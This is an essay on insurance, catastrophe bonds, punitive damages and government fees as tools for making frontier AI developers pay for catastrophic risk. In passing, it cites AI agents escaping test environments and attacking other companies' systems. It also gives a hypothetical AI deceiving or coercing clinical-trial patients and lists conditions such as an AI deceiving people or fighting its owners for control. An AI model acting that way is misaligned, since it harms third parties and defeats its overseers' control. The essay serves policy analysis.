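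Some insurers run simulated tests of a model to estimate how often it makes mistakes. This is a sensible way to price errors that happen once in 1,000 uses, but a test would have to be enormous to measure a disaster that happens once in a billion. Near misses could help insurers estimate these rarer risks. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. An insurer could learn a lot from these attacks, but they may not appear in claims data because they caused no reported damage.

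An insurer may also already carry more AI risk than it realises, through ordinary business policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. If a flaw in one model harms thousands of businesses, the insurer could face claims under their policies as well as under the developer's. It is reasonable for an insurer to refuse more AI risk until it knows how much of this "silent" risk it has taken on.

Insurers have behaved this way with other catastrophic risks. Before the attacks of September 2001, American property policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Afterwards, reinsurers withdrew and many insurers excluded it. Cover became widely available again after Congress passed a law in 2002 that requires insurers to offer it and the government to share the largest losses. American insurers also introduced a standard exclusion for viruses in 2006, after the SARS outbreak, so many businesses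 that closed during the pandemic in 2020 could not claim for their lost income. Pandemic cover for businesses remains rare.

Cyber insurance is the more hopeful precedent. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and some of them claimed under property policies that did not mention cyberattacks. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, then told its insurers to state explicitly by 2020 whether their property policies covered cyber losses. Specialist cyber insurance has since become a large business. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* finds that AI cover is following a similar course, with some insurers adding AI exclusions and others launching policies written for AI.

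But the cyber market has grown partly by leaving out the worst events. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required cyber policies to exclude government attacks that seriously impair another country's ability to function. AI insurers could do the same, selling plenty of cover for chatbot mistakes and very little for catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry coordinates. A $5 billion policy would be 100 times the size of Munich Re's largest but would cover only 5% of that report's $100 billion scenario.

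## Would requiring security from AI developers reduce catastrophic risk?

As of mid-November 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union appears to require developers of general-purpose AI models to hold insurance, a bond or a reserve against the harm they might cause. The closest American rule is California's requirement that companies testing self-driving cars on public roads show they can pay $5 million through insurance, a surety bond or their own funds.

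California's main law on advanced models, SB 53, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The cap applies to fines, so victims can still sue for more. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, relied more on liability, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

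Other proposals would give developers some protection from lawsuits. According to Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five private organisations to certify developers, and a certificate helps a developer in court without fully shielding it. As Weil describes it, California's SB 813 offered to shield developers from liability if they met privately written standards. He wrote in July that the bill had failed for the session, though later reports contradict him.

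The most developed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which two House members from opposite parties introduced in July. It would require companies that train the most capable models to publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verifiers (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Weil notes that Congress would have to amend the bill to add an insurance requirement. Published summaries of two rival plans, Senator Maria Cantwell's framework (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*) and Anthropic's draft bill (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026), don't mention insurance or bonds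 either.

Congress might prevent a state from acting first. The draft package that preceded the FRONTIER Act would impose a three-year ban on state laws about how developers build models. A state law that required insurance before training might fall under that ban.

Lawmakers are paying more attention to liability. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A week earlier, senators from both parties had called for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models (Grande, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills that cover company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). But President Trump has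 suggested he would not sign new rules for AI (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

These liability bills matter for any later insurance mandate, because a liability insurer pays only what its client owes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) made this point in objecting to a California expert report that recommended insurance without liability. If courts rarely held a developer responsible, it would pay a low premium however dangerous its models were.

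The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. A revised Product Liability Directive will still apply to software sold from December 2026, so people injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The revised directive doesn't require the maker to set aside money to pay them.

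### Treating AI developers like reactor owners

Trout's 2024 paper proposes compulsory cover for AI developers, an idea it borrows from nuclear law. The rules would apply only to "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. A statute might define these by their cost, by the kind of technical failure, by the type of threat (a biological weapon, for example) or by what they damaged, such as a power grid.

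The developer would be strictly liable for these events. It could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the losses, but it would lose most other defences. It alone would be liable, even if another business was running the model, and it would have to buy insurance. In return, the law would cap its liability.

Making only one company liable lets the available insurance cover more, because otherwise the developer, the cloud provider and the business using the model might each buy cover against the same disaster. But a utility that carelessly connected a model to its power grid would then owe the public nothing. Trout replies that users can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous. This is plausible for an agent that escapes its developer's own tests, but less so for one that a customer has given too much access.

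Trout argues that a cap well above what a company has would weaken deterrence only a little, because insurers won't sell unlimited cover and the company can't pay more than it has. He also expects that raising the cap far above a level such as $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

A $200 billion cap on liability was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. Anthropic is worth about $1.8 trillion, so the cap would limit its liability to 11% of its value. Like any cap, it would also give a developer no reason to reduce the damage from a disaster if the damage would still exceed the cap. And if a higher cap leads a developer to do less, that may be the right response to a very dangerous activity. Trout answers that AI also has benefits developers can't charge for, so a developer that had to pay the full cost of its accidents might do too little.

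His best argument for compulsory insurance applies even if developers could pay for the damage they cause. The companies most willing to build a risky system are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% while its insurer puts it at 1%. The developer would value $2 billion of cover at about $2 million a year, but the insurer would charge at least $20 million. Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay according to the insurer's estimate, and the insurer loses money if that estimate is wrong.

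### A broad mandate or a narrow one

Trout's 2025 article compares two ways of writing the requirement.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | A wide range, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
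| Exclusions | Insurers may choose them | None for biological, chemical or nuclear harm, failures of critical infrastructure, or the combined effects of many AI agents |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no captives |
| Likely provider | Competing specialist insurers, and captives for the largest companies | A mutual or a compulsory insurers' pool |

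Trout thinks the broad mandate would achieve very little. Insurers would compete for new customers and wait to learn the right price from claims. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes, and state regulators would probably let them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through the captives they already own.

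Nobody now sells the cover that the narrow mandate would require. After talking to insurers, Trout concludes that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit, but that supply would probably fail much above $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could compel insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool that covers what ordinary insurers won't. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. He expects the pool to charge more and do less to prevent losses.

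Cover of $2 billion would cost $120–200 million a year if priced at 6–10% of the limit. That is at most 0.4% of Anthropic's projected revenue for 2026, so the price alone would hardly slow the company down. The potential loss would also be small. If five developers shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million, or about 0.02% of Anthropic's market value.

The stronger case for a mutual is that it would pay for independent inspection. Five members would contribute $600 million to $1 billion a year. Even a tenth of that would exceed what the American nuclear liability pool could spend if it devoted about two-thirds of its premiums to inspection. If cover were compulsory, a developer would also need the mutual's approval to operate, though the law may limit this power. Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that American antitrust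 law gives insurers considerable freedom but doesn't allow them to boycott, so a mutual couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily and would need safety standards clear enough to justify a refusal.

The members would also compete much more directly than the electric utilities that set up the nuclear industry's inspection body. Most of those utilities had their own territories, so they lost few customers by sharing a safety lesson. An AI developer would be letting engineers from rival companies examine an unreleased model. The mutual could hire permanent staff and keep members' secrets from one another, but it would then lose some of the expertise that makes a mutual attractive.

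Trout's narrow mandate leaves out small developers, which makes sense given how much a full policy could cost. Anthropic's framework for a federal law would apply to companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year from AI. At the prices insurers mentioned to Trout, a developer just above that threshold would have to spend 24–40% of its AI revenue on $2 billion of cover. Bonds in Texas drove out many of the worst oil producers, but an insurance price based mainly on how little the insurer knows would drive out careful start-ups along with careless ones.

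Exempting small developers also has a drawback, because they have too little to lose for liability to deter them, and a modest policy might change their behaviour more than a $2 billion policy would change Anthropic's. Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with the scale of a developer's activity. That would be fairer if "activity" included the capability of the developer's models as well as its sales.

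### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds are one way to make up for the shortage of insurance. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that each leading developer sponsor one, voluntarily or as a condition of a licence.

Suppose investors pay $100 million for a developer's bond. A separate company, set up only to hold the money, keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. The investors get their $100 million back when the bond ends, unless a disaster that meets the bond's definition occurs first. In that case, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the harm, and the investors lose that amount.

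Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Investors want far more than their average loss to take on unfamiliar risks, so they would charge that 2% plus another four to six times that amount, for a coupon of 10–14%. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350–500 million of cover, at most 0.5% of a $100 billion disaster. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

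The bond's coupon would depend partly on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", a safety score that outside testers would give each developer. A better score would lower the coupon, but the saving would be small. Cutting the coupon from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year on a $100 million bond. If five developers each issued $1 billion in bonds, forming a $5 billion market, each would save $40 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's projected revenue. But developers would have to disclose their risks and admit auditors before anyone would buy the bonds, and that might improve safety more than the coupon would.

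A market price for catastrophic risk would be useful but hard to interpret. A 12% coupon is equally consistent with an expected annual loss of 1%, 2% or 4%, if investors demand an extra 11, five or two times that loss, respectively. Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they distrusted the bonds' wording, or because a disaster would cost them their money just as their AI shares collapsed.

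Differences in price would be more informative. If two developers sold bonds on identical terms and one had to pay 15% while the other paid 10%, it would probably mean that investors considered the first more dangerous. But this is true only if investors form their own opinions, and any part of the coupon fixed by the index merely reflects the testers' score. No price could show how bad the worst disaster might be, because investors lose the same $100 million whether it costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

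The trigger, the condition for paying out, decides which disasters count:

| Trigger | Main advantage | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages against the developer | It follows legal responsibility | Victims may wait years, and get nothing if they can't prove which model harmed them |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources | It can pay quickly | It would miss a person who used AI to make a pathogen, and might pay when nobody was harmed |
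| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Nobody has to identify the developer responsible | Careless and careful developers share the consequences |

A badly written trigger could reward a developer for an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If a bond had paid OpenAI as soon as its agents escaped their test environment, the company would have received investors' money after a serious failure of control. Reti and Weil suggest a better design, in which a technical failure moves the money into a protected account and a court later decides whether to release it. That would prevent a windfall for the developer, but victims would again have to wait for the court.

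Investors also have less control over a developer than an insurer does. They can demand a higher coupon on the next bond, but a scattered group of funds can't easily inspect the developer or insist on a new safeguard during the bond's term. Once sold, the bond covers claims that the developer would otherwise have paid, so, like insurance, it can weaken the developer's incentive to take care.

### Asking for cash instead

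A regulator could avoid the pricing problem by requiring a cash deposit. Nobody would have to estimate the chance of a disaster or persuade an insurer to cover it, and the developer would lose its own money if one occurred.

Requiring a deposit from the richest developers would help victims more than it would deter disasters. In the earlier example of a disaster that destroyed Anthropic's business, victims collected only about $24 billion of their $100 billion, because suppliers claimed most of the company's cash. If $50 billion of that cash had been reserved for victims in a deposit, they would have collected about $60 billion. A $2 billion deposit would have added only $1.4 billion. Shareholders would have lost the whole company with or without a deposit, so requiring one would give them almost no new reason to prevent the disaster.

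If money on deposit earned four percentage points less than Anthropic could make elsewhere, a $50 billion deposit would cost it $2 billion a year. That is far more than the premium on a $2 billion policy, and might slow the company's growth a little. But a deposit would not subject the company to inspection. A reserve held in Anthropic's own accounts would do even less to reduce risk, since the company already has the cash and suppliers could still claim it.

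### Can insurers tell a safe developer from a dangerous one?

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law, and Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy, think that liability and insurance will do little to make advanced AI safer. They base this on cyber insurance. They recall that the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting in 2012 on how to expand that market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

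The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They relied on long questionnaires, which a company could answer truthfully while leaving itself exposed, for example by using strong login checks everywhere except on a few old accounts. A company that improved its security often paid the same premium as before. The surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

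Cyber insurers learned less than expected even from their own claims records. After a cyberattack, the lawyers they provided sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the information in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect worse problems with AI because companies can conceal most incidents, models change quickly, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They make an exception for accidents such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent. For other risks, they want governments to require testing and incident reports now, because waiting for insurers to collect the data delayed progress in cybersecurity by about two decades.

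Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously, and they largely agree on a few basic defences to require of every client. He adds that testing an AI model is much cheaper than staging a reactor accident. His 2025 article also shows that cyber insurers have set their overall prices fairly well. In 2017, the year of the huge NotPetya attack, they paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims.

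That figure doesn't answer the main objection. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude pricing can keep insurers solvent, but they doubt that it makes clients safer. Trout's more relevant reply is that even a crude premium restrains activity. If an insurer charges by size, a company that expands must pay more even if the insurer knows nothing about its safeguards. This matches Shavell's finding that insurers who can't observe how careful their clients are may still discourage a dangerous activity.

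But the premium has to be large enough to affect the developer's decisions. A 1% yearly chance of $100 billion in harm costs society $1 billion a year on average. A premium of $200 million for $2 billion of cover would charge the developer for only a fifth of that. Revenue is also a poor measure of risk. A developer earns nothing from a model it is still testing, yet the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. Weil suggests basing premiums on things an insurer can check before any loss, including the computing power used for training, safety test results and how widely the developer releases the model. This would discourage risk much better than a charge on sales, because the insurer would reassess the price when the developer began a new training run or decided to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it.

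Weil also argues that insurers would have more at stake in judging safety than the verifiers proposed in the FRONTIER Act. Developers would choose and pay those verifiers, much as banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that approved bad mortgage securities before 2008. An insurer that approves an unsafe developer may have to pay the claims. Weil concedes that this advantage disappears for the most extreme disasters, because the insurer couldn't pay for them and so has little more at stake than an auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks.

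He expects insurers to reduce those risks indirectly, because better containment and protection against model theft prevent both moderate and extreme disasters. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for this, since a similar containment failure could do far more harm with a more capable model. The argument is weaker for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because a developer might have no smaller claims of that kind before the first catastrophe for the insurer to learn from.

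Some of the people in this debate have a commercial interest in it. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, which would probably gain from more demand for AI insurance, although the mutual he prefers would take catastrophic coverage away from ordinary insurers. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist, argues for AI insurance by comparing it to the fire insurance that rewarded safer building in Philadelphia. Trout says he did the research for the 2025 article before he joined the company and that it didn't fund the work. His 2024 paper also predates the job. Weil is a law professor who advises legislators, and Schwarcz and Wolff are academics.

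Requiring insurance could make people less careful if they took cover as proof of safety. *LawAI Research Notes I*, an independent research note, warns that developers could advertise their cover as such proof and release riskier models because someone else bears part of the loss. They might also take longer to fix a problem after an incident. A $2 billion policy shows only that an insurer will risk $2 billion on a developer. If legal fees count towards that limit, $300 million in fees would leave $1.7 billion for victims. A regulator could reduce the danger of false reassurance by requiring the insurer to publish what it inspected and which risks it could not assess.

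### When developers are racing each other

Trout began his 2025 article expecting to find that the main problem was developers' inability to pay. He changed his mind partly because of a thought experiment in which OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run the companies, would not behave very differently, and concludes that other pressures matter more.

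The thought experiment shows less than he suggests. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, so it already had much more than $20 billion to lose, and the standard model also predicts that a reserve of that size would barely change its behaviour. His evidence about competition is better. OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and newspapers reported that leading developers had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them after release. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted more priority for safety research. Developers win customers by fixing a chatbot's everyday mistakes, but usually not by preventing a disaster that may never happen.

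A race to be first can outweigh even a very large threat of loss, as another illustrative example shows. Suppose the first developer to reach a new level of capability gains $1 trillion in value, and six months of extra safety testing would cut one company's chance of being first by five percentage points. The delay would cost its owners $50 billion on average. Suppose the testing would also halve the chance of a disaster that wipes out their $1.8 trillion company, from 1% to 0.5%. That reduction in risk is worth only $9 billion to them, so they skip the tests. A $2 billion bond, made up entirely of new money, would add $10 million to the benefit of testing.

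Most of the $50 billion is a cost to the company but not to the public, because a rival collects the prize instead. Competition can therefore make a company take too little care even when it stands to lose far more than the harm it might do. A larger bond could in principle outweigh the prize, but in this example it would have to put another $8.2 trillion at risk.

A related problem is that developers may underfund safety research that benefits them all. Suppose a $100 million project would save each of five developers $40 million in expected losses. None would pay for it alone, although together they would save $200 million. Weil, who is more optimistic about liability than most, accepts in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability can't solve this problem by itself. A mutual that insured all five could fund the project and spread the cost among them.

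It could also make all five do the six months of testing. None would then fall behind the others, so the $50 billion reason for skipping the tests would disappear. If compulsory insurance reduces catastrophic risk at the largest developers, it would probably do so mainly in this way, and the size of the policy would matter less than the insurer's power to stop a company that refused to test. A government regulator could impose the same tests without any insurance, if it had the expertise and the legal authority.

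The developers seem to want some kind of coordination. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and WLRN reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Such statements are easy to make, but they fit Trout's view that each company finds it hard to slow down alone. But an American mandate wouldn't bind developers in China. If an American company thought a Chinese rival might overtake it during those six months, it would again have a strong reason to resist the tests.

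## What can create an incentive for the losses above the security?

No bond or insurance policy can make a developer pay money that neither it nor its insurer has. Suppose a developer can pay $100 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $0.1 billion. The other $0.9 billion gives it no reason to be careful. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to make someone bear that cost.

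### Extra damages after smaller accidents

A developer may be unable to pay in full for a catastrophe, so Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging it for that risk after accidents it can still afford. A court would make the developer compensate the victims and then pay punitive damages, which go beyond the harm done, for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

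Weil gives an example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. An AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug and can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them. A few fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer could not have been sure beforehand that a system willing to do this would do nothing worse.

In the illustrative case, the extra damages have to average $0.9 billion a year. The amount for each accident depends on how often such accidents happen:

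| Yearly chance of a related smaller accident | Extra damages needed per accident | What the developer can pay | Expected extra payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $18 billion | $18 billion | $900 million |
| 2% | $45 billion | $45 billion | $900 million |
| 0.9% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $900 million |
| 0.5% | $180 billion | $100 billion | $500 million |
| 0.1% | $900 billion | $100 billion | $100 million |

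The smaller accidents must be at least nine times as common as the catastrophe, or the developer will be unable to pay the extra damages either. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, they must be 99 times as common. Weil points out in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, that the accidents need not actually happen, because the prospect of paying deters the developer. But the developer must still think the accidents are fairly likely.

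The same precautions must also prevent both the smaller accidents and the catastrophe. If courts added $18 billion to the damages for every smaller accident, a precaution that halved those accidents but left the catastrophe just as likely would save the developer $450 million a year in extra damages. A precaution that halved only the chance of the catastrophe would save the developer $50 million, although it would save society $500 million. The developer would choose the first precaution, even though the second is better for society.

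Weil's formula tries to correct this. The extra damages for a particular victim are

N · (P/T) · (E/A).

N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for, P is the victim's ordinary damages, and T is all the ordinary damages that the developer's conduct is likely to cause. E measures how closely the victim's accident is related to the catastrophe. E is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of this kind of accident also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%. A is the average of E over all compensable harm.

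Suppose half the ordinary damages come from AI agents that escape their test environments (E = 0.9) and half from bad advice to customers (E = 0.1). The average E is 0.5, so escapes account for 90% of the $900 million and bad advice for 10%. If each has a 2.5% chance of happening in a year, the developer pays an extra $32.4 billion for an escape and an extra $3.6 billion for a case of bad advice.

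Under this formula, a developer that only makes small accidents rarer pays more for each one, so it saves nothing on the extra damages as long as it can afford them. But if it cut related accidents from 5% to 0.5% a year without reducing the risk of catastrophe, its expected extra payments would fall from $900 million to $500 million, because it couldn't pay the larger damages in full. Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that companies might eliminate the warnings without doing much about the danger. He would therefore give heavy weight to E, but this doesn't help when the developer can't pay the resulting damages.

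A court would also need a figure for N. Weil wants it to reflect what a reasonable person could have estimated when the developer trained or released the model. Specialists could test whether the model was capable of each route to catastrophe and how likely it was to take it, though their estimate of the total risk would leave out any route they had not thought of. Weil thinks errors by juries are acceptable as long as they aren't biased in one direction. But if one expert put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 1%, the extra damages in the 5% case would be $1.8 billion or $180 billion. Because the damages would depend so much on testimony, Trout (2024) has a point when he warns in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that developers may find good lawyers a safer investment than better safeguards.

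American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. An $18 billion award for a $10 million injury would be 1,800 times the harm. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to change these rules themselves. A state legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, but the constitutional question would remain. Weil was still advocating such punitive damages in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he would combine them with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

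Some near misses would also lead to no damages, because a court can award them only to someone who has suffered harm. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped their test environment but attacked nobody, no victim could have sued, even though containment would have failed in the same way. A regulator could fine the developer instead.

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a simpler rule in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control before they notice. Hanson reasoned that for every such disaster there would be many failed versions of it, and that a developer who had to pay heavily for those would also work to avoid the worst one. The developer would be strictly liable and would owe

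D = (M + H) · F^k.

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose M and F. k is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven concern the system: it improved itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceived people, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control or stole property. The eighth is that the owners monitored it negligently.

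If M were $1 billion and F were 2, a $10 million accident that met four conditions would cost about $16 billion. That is close to the $18 billion needed when related accidents have a 5% yearly chance, but less than a tenth of the $180 billion needed at 0.5%. Hanson's formula does not account for how often near misses happen or how bad the catastrophe would be. Weil adds that it weights every condition equally and that many of them, such as self-improvement, are matters of degree, so juries would still need to use judgment. He is right that his own formula is designed to measure the correct quantity. But engineers can work out a rough price from Hanson's formula before they release a model, and that may influence them more than a jury's later estimate.

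Neither proposal helps with catastrophes that arrive without warning. For example, a terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen might succeed at the first attempt. Weil (2024) accepts this limitation in *The limits of liability*, and notes that courts may also struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country where people were hurt.

### Making rival developers pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the leading developers should jointly cover whatever one of them can't pay. Friedman models this on the state guaranty association, through which insurers pay the customers of a failed competitor. American reactor owners already share the cost of an accident, but only up to a fixed amount.

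Suppose there are five developers, each able to pay $100 billion. If one causes the $1 trillion catastrophe, it pays $100 billion, the other four pay $400 billion between them, and $500 billion remains unpaid. The developer responsible loses no more than it would without shared liability, so any improvement in its behaviour has to come from pressure by the other four. Each of them now expects to lose $100 million a year from the risk that it causes a catastrophe, so they have a good reason to take an interest in its safeguards.

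But each developer may leave the checking to the others, just as it may leave safety research to them. Friedman expects the developers to solve this by forming a mutual, as many large American law firms have done even though they compete for clients. They might not agree to form one unless the law required it.

Friedman would divide the bill by each developer's risk, measured by its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. He argues that this would reward safer companies, but these measures mostly reflect size. A developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe the same share, so the formula would do more to discourage growth than to discourage carelessness.

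The others would normally start paying only when the responsible developer had nothing left. Friedman also considers an earlier trigger, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might pass to someone less scrupulous. An earlier trigger could greatly weaken deterrence. If the others paid everything above $20 billion, the developer would have only a fifth as much to lose. Friedman suggests treating their payments as loans, which would restore much of the incentive if the developer survived to repay them.

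Competition law makes some of this cooperation risky. In September 2026, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that rival developers could discuss safety. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI said it didn't need a waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

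Whether developers need protection from antitrust law depends on what they agree to do. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks, and that officials seem willing to treat other safety work similarly. But the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, courts could see an agreement to slow down as an illegal restriction of output. Developers can therefore probably share a containment tool, but they would take a much greater legal risk by agreeing to delay all their models for six months of testing. Unfortunately, the joint delay is the agreement that would remove the racing problem.

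Congress may loosen the rules slightly. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that two senators had proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Friedman would go further by including an exemption for safety agreements in the law that created joint liability.

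No exemption would help if a loss exceeded the whole industry's assets. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI together are worth about $3.1 trillion, or 19% of that, and a catastrophe at one would probably cut the value of both. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt all the developers, they have no financial reason to keep it from growing. In the example, they would lose the same $500 billion whether the harm was $500 billion or $1 trillion.

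### A premium paid to the government

A government could instead collect the missing $0.9 billion as a yearly charge. This doesn't depend on a smaller accident happening or on a developer being rich enough to pay for a catastrophe. The charge would be less than 2% of Anthropic's projected revenue for 2026.

Trout has worked out a scheme of this kind, in which the government would cover disasters that private insurers can't, and any developer that trained a model using more than a certain amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. The fee is in effect a tax on the risk that a developer creates for everyone else. It encourages care only if it falls when the risk falls. A precaution that halved the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe should reduce the fee by $450 million a year. Trout notes that the American government used to charge reactor owners a fixed rate multiplied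 by a plant's maximum power. An owner could lower that fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running a plant more safely.

Weil doubts that a government could do better with AI. Carbon dioxide is easy to tax because every ton does the same damage, but two AI models of the same size may differ enormously in how dangerous they are. He adds that a government able to measure a model's danger before release might simply decide whether to allow it.

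Trout proposes that a government agency estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do, and regularly survey many experts, including the developers, to estimate how likely each one is. To encourage honest answers, the agency would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the experts predict that 20% of them will put a risk above 1%, but 35% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more widespread than others realise, so they usually do best by giving it honestly, provided they expect most of the others to be honest too.

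Developers would still want to understate the danger, because they pay the fee. Trout would leave out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee, have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and fine anyone who colluded. A developer might then exaggerate the risks to raise its rivals' fees. A more basic problem is that the method rewards honesty and effort, not accuracy. If most experts share the same mistake, the survey will reproduce it, and there is no series of past catastrophes to correct them. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. Even so, the survey would be a better basis for the fee than computing power alone. The government could also publish the range of answers as well as the average.

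He would spend the revenue on safety research, adding to what developers contribute themselves. Under the matching rule he recommends, a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The rule favors projects that many developers find useful, which each would otherwise leave to someone else.

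Another objection to government cover, raised in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), is that the public would bear the losses while companies keep the profits. The paper also warns of a race to the bottom in regulation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* replies that a government that promises help in advance can ask for something in return. Public money, like payments from rival developers, should start only when the developer has nothing left, because otherwise the developer would have less to lose. If the government charged no fee, victims would be better protected, but the $0.9 billion would still not influence the developer.

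### Shareholders, lenders and managers

The law could also let victims claim from shareholders, who now lose only what they have invested. Until the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks could owe up to the face value of their shares if the bank failed, on top of losing their investment. If the illustrative developer's $100 billion is its market value, and its shareholders must pay another $100 billion after a catastrophe, the expected harm that nobody bears falls from $0.9 billion to $0.8 billion a year.

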